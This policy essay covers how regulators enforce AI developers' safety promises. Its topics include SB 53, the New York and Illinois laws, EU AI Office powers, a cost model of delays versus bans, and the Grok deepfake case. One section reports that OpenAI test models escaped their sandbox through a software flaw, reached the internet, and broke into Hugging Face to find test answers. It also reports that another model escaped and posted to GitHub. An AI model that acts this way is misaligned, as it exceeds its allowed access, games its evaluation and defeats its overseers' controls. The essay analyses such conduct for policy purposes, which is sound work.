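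OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

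The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over the model had become public by early December.

A court could decide what the framework's words meant, which nobody could do while the framework was purely voluntary. If Bonta sued over a misleading statement about compliance, OpenAI could argue that it had read an ambiguous text in good faith. If he sued over a failure to follow the framework, good faith would not be a defence under the statute, although a judge might consider it when setting the penalty.

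OpenAI would still have a decent argument that its reading was correct, and the state would need to show that the framework in force in February bound the company under SB 53. The penalty might be small, but other developers would learn from a ruling how much an ambiguous sentence can excuse. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company need only pick a plan, follow it and be honest about it.

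### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July incident

SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to tell California about the most serious loss of control that any developer had disclosed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

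The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, one from the theft or alteration of model weights and the other from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. None of these three covers a data breach in which nobody was hurt.

The fourth part covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too generous to the company because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. A better argument for OpenAI is that exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deception, and that the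 higher catastrophic risk is hard to prove. The developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour qualifies, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn what happened.

OpenAI had also disclosed the day before that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Even when an incident does count, the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public-records requests. The public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

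On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

OpenAI proposed defining an incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not a model that escaped its sandbox and only posted something on GitHub, though the state might learn more from a harmless escape than from the damage after a serious one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't think the work is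 finished. Singer and colleagues also think California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonising with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules. The bill that legislators originally passed was less closely aligned with California's law, and in November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a better model because it required reasonable safety protocols. New York amended the Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

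Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which copies much of California's law but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same | Much the same |
| Outside audits | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Optional, with similar disclosure | Compulsory every year |
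| State body | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Duties that an equivalent federal standard could satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, frameworks and audits |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California shortens this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. KPMG notes that the Illinois agency administers the state's law in consultation with the attorney general.

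Audits have been the most contested part of these laws. According to CSIS, legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage, and New York took one out of RAISE after fierce opposition. Illinois succeeded in requiring audits, and OpenAI endorsed the bill. With an annual audit, someone outside the company checks whether it followed its framework, even if no employee speaks up, but the auditor still has to work from a framework that the company wrote.

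### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress can override state AI laws but so far has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither that order nor the policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 can repeal a state law. The FTC argues that a federal regulatory scheme overrides some state laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state laws this way.

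The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Their original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The amendment OpenAI wants would create a new duty to report incidents, so the original text would probably have blocked it.

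On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Her proposal would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI that builds its successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, but they won't have enough seats to override a presidential veto alone.

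The companies disagree somewhat about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants a federal law built on the three state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic argues that Congress should pre-empt state laws only if it enacts federal rules at least as strong as the toughest measures the company has proposed, and that even then pre-emption should be narrow.

The three states have each prepared for a federal law by letting their officials recognise a federal standard that is equivalent or stricter, which developers may then follow instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) suggests that these clauses could help the state laws survive in court by reducing conflicts that a judge might resolve in favour of federal law. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then breaks it still violates state law.

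### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU also asks companies to write safety frameworks, but through a voluntary code that supplements compulsory duties. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, kinds of risk and kinds of harm than any American state.

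These duties have applied since August 2025, but for models on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duties. Under its safety and security chapter, companies commit to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

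Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign, or that later leave the Code, have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. A signatory that breaks the Code has not automatically broken the Act, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance and must explain why what it did instead was good enough.

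A developer that deleted a threshold from its safety framework would face stricter rules in Europe. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming a change. The AI Office could also ask whether the remaining safeguards keep the risk acceptable, which California cannot do under SB 53. The company would still have written its own standard for acceptable risk, but it would have to defend that standard to a regulator.

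The EU's incident rules are broader in practice than the AI Act's definition suggests. The Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a hack with no physical effects might not count. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and that the Code has similar wording. A court could decide that the guidelines go further than the Act allows. Until then, it is safer to rely on them than on the definition alone, because only the Commission enforces these rules.

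### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine companies over these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to change its practices. It can make the company reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

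The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August. Although a request is not an accusation, a company can be fined just for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in its answer. This gives the AI Office more leverage than the members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI in October. A request can also reveal differences between a company's published framework and what its staff do.

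The Act also lets the Commission settle a case much as competition authorities do. During talks with the AI Office, a company can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The company would avoid an order, and the Commission would get a binding commitment about safety itself, which competition law could provide only when a broken safety promise also harmed competition. The Act is less explicit than competition law about the penalty for breaking such a commitment, so the Commission would do well to state the consequences in its decision. When it sets a fine, it must take into account both these commitments and any the company made under the Code.

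Competitor clauses fit badly with this system. The AI Office strictly interprets clauses that rely on rivals' risks, and the structure of the Act supports that interpretation because each provider must reduce the risks from its own models. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, and OpenAI uses its competitor clause to loosen the matching safeguards on its own model. OpenAI could probably meet its own condition about overall risk, since the rival's model is already available. But in Europe, it would also have to show that the risk from its own model was acceptable, and the rival's behaviour would do little to show that.

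Companies fairly object that withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if the AI Office accepted this argument from every company, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the rest. Under the Act, the Office can deal with that developer directly if the developer offers its model in the EU.

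## Choosing between accepting a delay and imposing a prohibition

Suppose a company has promised a safeguard by a certain date, asks for six more months, and wants to keep selling its product in the meantime. A regulator can accept the delay or prohibit the product until the safeguard is ready. The choice mainly arises when the company has given a binding commitment or an undertaking, or when the product may break a law. Legislatures face the same choice when companies ask them to postpone a law.

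### A simple cost model

A small model with invented numbers shows which facts matter most. The units could be millions of dollars or any other measure that puts harms and benefits on one scale.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm per month while the product stays on sale without the safeguard | 2 |
| b | Benefit the public loses per month under a prohibition | 3 |
| T | Months of delay | 6 |
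| p | Chance that the company delivers at the end of the delay | Varies |
| K | Cost of having to enforce late if it doesn't deliver | 20 |
| E | Cost of enforcing a prohibition now | 4 |

The expected loss from accepting the delay is hT + (1 − p)K. The first term is the harm over six months, 2 × 6 = 12, and the second is the expected loss from the regulator having to enforce late. Prohibiting the product now leads to a loss of bT + E = 3 × 6 + 4 = 22, whatever the company would have done.

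| Chance of delivery (p) | Cost of accepting the delay | Cost of prohibiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 | 22 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 22 | 22 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 12 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 | 22 | Prohibit |

K is much larger than E because late enforcement is harder. By then customers depend on the product, rivals may have copied it, and the harm continues while the regulator builds a case.

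The regulator has to estimate p, and the best evidence is what the company has already done. The regulator can ask whether staff have started work, how much the company has spent, and whether it met earlier deadlines. These signs can mislead. xAI's placeholder draft looked bad in February 2025, but the company published a fuller safety framework six months later.

The answer also depends on how h compares with b. If the harm were 4 a month instead of 2, the public would lose at least 24 from accepting the delay, so the regulator should prohibit the product even if the company were certain to deliver. With the original numbers, the public loses more from a month of prohibition than from a month of harm, so a longer delay strengthens the case for accepting. Over twelve months, the public would lose 40 from prohibition, and accepting would be better as long as p was above 0.2.

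### Repeated delays and irreversible harm

Granting one company a delay may make other companies less likely to deliver. Suppose the first company has a 0.8 probability of delivering, and two rivals are waiting to see whether it gets a six-month delay before they request the same. If the regulator refuses, the rivals take their deadlines seriously and each also has a 0.8 probability of delivering. If it agrees, they move staff to other projects and their probability falls to 0.4.

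If the regulator grants the first delay, it loses 16. It then does best to prohibit both rivals' products at a loss of 22 each, for a total of 60. If it refuses the first delay, it loses 22 but can then safely grant the rivals' requests at a loss of 16 each, for a total of 54. Leniency reduces the loss on the first company by 6 but increases the loss on the others by 12.

This result is uncomfortable because the regulator would refuse the company that asked first, which would probably have kept its word, and then give its rivals the extra time. A court might well object. The effect also depends on the rivals drawing the wrong lesson, and they are less likely to do so if the regulator explains why the first company's circumstances were unusual.

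Even a very small chance of irreversible harm can make prohibition the better choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the unprotected product causes a disaster costing 1,000 during the delay. That adds 10 to the expected cost of accepting the delay, so at a p of 0.8 the cost rises from 16 to 26 and prohibition becomes cheaper. Even if the company were certain to deliver, accepting would cost 22, the same as prohibition.

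The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure the 1% or the 1,000 with any confidence, and a regulator that picks a large enough disaster can justify prohibiting almost anything. The regulator should at least have evidence for a particular route to the disaster, such as tests in which the model helped with the difficult steps of making a weapon.

### Persuasion backed by a threat

Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* argues that regulators should start with persuasion and move to sanctions only if they have to. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

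Responsive regulation is usually drawn as a pyramid. A regulator spends most of its time at the wide base, where it persuades and advises. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then fines, and at the top it can close a business down. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) summarises the rule as seeking compliance through the least intrusive response that is possible and acceptable, and escalating if it doesn't work.

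The top of the pyramid matters even if the regulator seldom uses it. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that regulators motivate companies to cooperate at the base by signalling that they can escalate. In the cost model, a credible prohibition raises p. Braithwaite also argues that third parties, such as campaign groups, need to watch how regulators deal with companies, because otherwise money will capture and corrupt the regulators.

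Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which regulators start with mild measures and escalate if those fail, fits AI safety promises badly. Most voluntary commitments have no severe sanction for a regulator to escalate to. Escalation also takes time, and a developer may release several models while a regulator moves from a letter to a warning to a fine. Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption, so a regulator can start higher when the first failure could be catastrophic.

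*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter that negotiates with a regulator while a law is possible but not certain. With one company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists in the model, but how much the company cleans up depends on how likely the law is.

Suppose complying with a law would cost a company 100 and the law has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing to cooperate then costs the company 30 on average, so it should accept any voluntary deal that costs less than that. If the chance rises to 80%, it should accept a deal that costs up to 80.

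On this theory, American AI companies had good reason to make promises in 2023, when a federal law looked possible, and less reason to keep them as one became less likely. The timing fits, but competition between developers could also explain it.

Segerson and Miceli found that agreements are harder to reach with several companies, because each would like the others to do the work needed to avoid legislation. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry-wide target under the threat of an emissions tax. They found that some companies would still have a reason to take part, while the rest could benefit without contributing.

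### The carmakers' promise of 1998

Europe tried this kind of deal with its car industry. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU* summary. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

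The EU had wanted more than the industry promised. Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* gives the EU's goal as 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. But the Commission did not set a binding limit. Instead, according to the EU's later regulation on car emissions, it recognised the industry's promises in a formal recommendation in February 1999.

European carmakers met the agreement's intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, but that target was a poor test of whether they would reach 140 grams. The agreement required a cut of 46 grams over thirteen years, and the intermediate target required only 16 to 21 grams of that in the first eight. An industry that just met it would still have to cut 25 to 30 grams in the last five.

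The promise was also collective, so no single carmaker would have broken its word if the industry's average came out too high. Dawson and Segerson would expect some companies in that situation to leave the work to others.

Officials and campaigners expected the failure. In 2005 the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, complained that "nobody knows what the auto companies are planning to do" (IEMA, *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts*, 2005). A Commission source told Just Auto that the industry would miss its target, and that this was common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect" to say (*Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*). Transport & Environment, a campaign group for cleaner transport, noted that the official monitoring reports were regularly late.

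In 2008 the average new car sold in the EU still emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre. In April 2009 the EU replaced the carmakers' voluntary commitments with a binding average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target and fined those that missed it, so responsibility no longer rested with the industry as a whole.

Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) says that recognition of the industry's failure led to the binding targets, and that carmakers introduced fuel-saving models during 2008 partly in reaction to the coming regulation. Record oil prices and new emissions taxes also encouraged them to do so, so the threat of a law was not the only cause. Average emissions fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, although laboratory tests increasingly understated emissions on the road.

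The Commission's decision to accept the promise was defensible in 1998, but it was a mistake to keep accepting it after about 2005, when the Commission's own staff no longer believed in it. The estimate of p had fallen sharply, and nothing in the agreement required the Commission to respond.

### Sexual images made with Grok

The Grok case moved much faster and involved a different kind of harm. In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users, and people began using them to undress real women and children in photographs. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 20,000 that appeared to depict children.

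xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers in January, and in the middle of the month announced that it had blocked some kinds of editing. Regulators then had to decide whether to trust it.

Rather than wait, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January ordering it to stop producing sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He cited state laws on both kinds of image and the Unfair Competition Law, and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response. The letter was not a court order, so xAI could have ignored it at the risk of a lawsuit. Bonta's demand covered only these images, whereas Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned the whole Grok chatbot.

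Ten days later, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on large online platforms. It saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. In effect, the Commission accepted a delay because it thought X was likely to fix the filters.

That looks like a misjudgement. In February Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit material on the platform in June. In November Virginia and Oregon sued, alleging among other things that the companies had misled consumers about what Grok would block.

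The company, which SpaceX bought in February and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. X's safety team said the people making these images were deliberately breaking its terms and that it would keep adjusting the protections "as these abusers change tactics", according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. Changing tactics are a real technical problem, but they are also a reason to keep the feature switched off until the protections work.

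Under the cost model, the case for prohibition is unusually clear here because the public loses almost nothing when nobody can make fake nude pictures of real people. If b is zero and the other numbers stay the same, prohibition costs 4, while accepting a six-month delay costs at least 12, even if the company is certain to deliver. Banning all of Grok is a harder decision because people also use the chatbot for ordinary things.

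The harm is also hard to undo, because copies of an image can keep circulating after a platform removes it. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that when the EU finally imposed a ban, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that removing content after the damage is done is not enough.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

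*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the lawmakers' reasons, explains that the ban applies to providers in two situations. Either they intended the system to make such images, or the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. A general image tool can therefore stay on sale if its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The law prohibits such a tool only until it has those safeguards, which is what a regulator would want in most disputes over a delayed safety promise.

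Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed another ban. The Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks from its services, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle would prefer the Commission to enforce that duty vigorously. The ban does forbid the harmful result itself, whereas a company can respond to a duty to assess risks with a weak report. But she is right that an unenforced ban has the same practical effect as an accepted delay. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a decision in its Grok case.

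### The EU's postponed rules

The EU introduced the ban in the same amendment that postponed some of its own rules. The AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants or help the police. Providers of these systems were to face strict duties from 2 August 2026. The amendment, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

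The main reason was that the public authorities were late. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready, and many member states had not set up enforcement bodies. A company can comply without an official standard, but it has to work out the details alone and risks guessing wrong.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay tied to a milestone. The rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027. For AI in products, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. The design was logical because the reason for the delay would also determine its length.

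Businesses disagreed about whether to link the delay to standards, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. SME United, which represents small companies, wanted the link. The telecoms industry wanted a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, preferred fixed dates. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains the objection to the link, which was that businesses would not have a fixed deadline because the Commission could start the countdown early.

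Lawmakers chose the fixed dates. Companies can now plan around them, but the public won't get earlier protection if the standards are ready early. The lawmakers also wrote in a recital that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "to avoid further delays", but a recital doesn't bind anyone on its own.

The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. It considered the changes technical and did not carry out a separate impact assessment, so there was no comparable figure for the harm from another sixteen months without the rules. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was among the groups that objected to the delay.

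The timing also rewarded companies that had waited. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had spent money to be ready for August gained little over those that had counted on a postponement. Companies will remember this when the new deadline approaches.

Still, the decision was probably better than enforcing rules that many national authorities were not ready to apply. Unlike xAI, most of the companies that benefited had not caused the problem. The mistake was deciding so late and setting no consequence if the authorities failed again.

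### The best arguments on each side

The strongest reason to accept a delay is that it can produce better information. Anthropic used its three extra days in 2024 to improve its tests, so a regulator that insisted on the original date would have received worse results. A rushed safeguard can also be worse than a late one if it gives customers false confidence.

Regulators also make fewer mistakes when they have more time. When the EU's ban on fake nude images took effect, the Commission had published only draft guidelines on what it covers, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies with legitimate image tools must therefore comply before they know exactly how officials will interpret "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The harm from this uncertainty is tolerable because the prohibited images have so little value, but it would be much greater under a vague ban on, say, models that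 help with biology.

The third consideration is cooperation, because regulators depend on companies to report their own problems. A company that expects a prohibition every time it admits a delay may stop admitting delays. California's use of OpenAI's own disclosures against it already gives developers a reason to disclose less.

The first argument for prohibition is clarity. If a company may not sell a product until a safeguard works, then the company, its customers and the courts all know what it has to do. An accepted delay leaves them arguing about whether the company is trying hard enough, as the Commission and the carmakers did for years.

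Prohibition also treats rivals equally. Virginia's attorney general alleges that X and xAI left out protections that other developers had adopted. If that is right, each month of patience with Grok left careful companies with a burden that a careless one avoided. Most of all, prohibition removes the reward for stalling. A company that keeps all its revenue while it is late has little reason to hurry, and it will plan around the regulator's willingness to wait.

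The case for accepting a delay depends on the company using the time, and the case for prohibition depends on the regulator having understood the danger correctly. A regulator can often find out within a few weeks which of these is true, so it has good reason not to settle the whole question on the first day.

### Conditional extensions

A regulator can grant extra time on terms that make the extension easy to end if the company falls behind. The simplest term is a milestone. Suppose the regulator grants the six months in the cost model but checks progress after two, and the check reliably shows whether the company will deliver. At a p of 0.4, there is a 40% chance that the company delivers, at a cost of 12. Otherwise the regulator prohibits the product for the remaining four months, which costs 4 for the harm in the first two months, 12 for the lost benefit and 4 for enforcement, or 20 in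 total. The expected cost is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 20 = 16.8, compared with 24 for the plain delay and 22 for the immediate prohibition.

No real check is that reliable, and a badly chosen one can be worse than none. The carmakers passed an intermediate test that let them leave most of the work until later. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has had a different problem with X (Ofcom, 2026). In May 2026 X committed to reviewing reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X must supply figures every quarter for a year.

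X's first report met the targets. But Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal content, because the targets measure how fast X reviews reported content, not whether it makes the right decision. Ofcom is at least comparing X's figures with its own tests. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent would be to measure how often attackers get past it, not how many hours staff spent building it.

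A standstill stops the risk from growing during the extension. Google accepted one of at least 60 days in the cookie case, and an AI developer could similarly promise not to offer a late model to new customers until the regulator has reviewed it. Under a weaker version in the DSA, large platforms must send the Commission a risk assessment before they launch functions that critically affect their risks, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* (2026). But the platform initially decides whether a new function meets that threshold, and the Commission has no fixed period in which to act on the assessment.

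A default ban takes effect automatically if the company misses the date, so the regulator doesn't have to start a new case, which accounts for a large part of K. If a default ban cut K from 20 to 10, the delay in the cost model would cost 18 at a p of 0.4. Even if the company were certain to fail, the delay would cost 22, the same as prohibiting the product at once. Companies would also be more likely to deliver because they would know the consequence of missing the date. But the default has to be believable, and fixed dates can easily move, as when the EU changed its own deadline six days before it arrived.

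When a regulator publishes its reasons for granting extra time, other companies are less likely to treat the extension as a precedent. If the regulator explains that it allowed the delay because an outside laboratory had burned down, a rival with an intact laboratory can't expect the same. Publication also lets Braithwaite's third parties check the decision, which they can't do when a regulator withholds the companies' names, as Ireland's data-protection regulator recently did.

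The table combines these terms in an invented case. A developer has promised independent tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and asks for six more months.

| When | Term |
|---|---|
| At the start | The regulator publishes its reasons and the terms. The developer may keep serving existing customers but may not add new ones. |
| Month 2 | An outside laboratory has a signed contract and access to the model. |
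| Month 4 | The laboratory sends its first results directly to the regulator. |
| Month 6 | The developer submits the finished tests and waits 30 days before it sells the model more widely. |
| Any date missed | The developer must block advanced biology questions until it catches up. |

The final term is deliberately narrow. Blocking one subject deprives the public of much less than withdrawing the model would, so the developer knows the regulator can apply the term without much hesitation.

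The EU's AI Office now has powers that suit such an arrangement. Under the July 2026 amendment, a company under investigation can offer commitments about an AI system built on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The Office can make them binding, and must publish its decision with the company's name. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case, impose a fine, or charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the penalty could reach about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months, so a delay would have to be very valuable to justify it.

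The Office must reject commitments that can't ensure effective compliance with the Act, so it could not accept a mere promise to do better. California's attorney general could get similar terms from a developer only by settling a case, because SB 53 lets the company set those terms itself.
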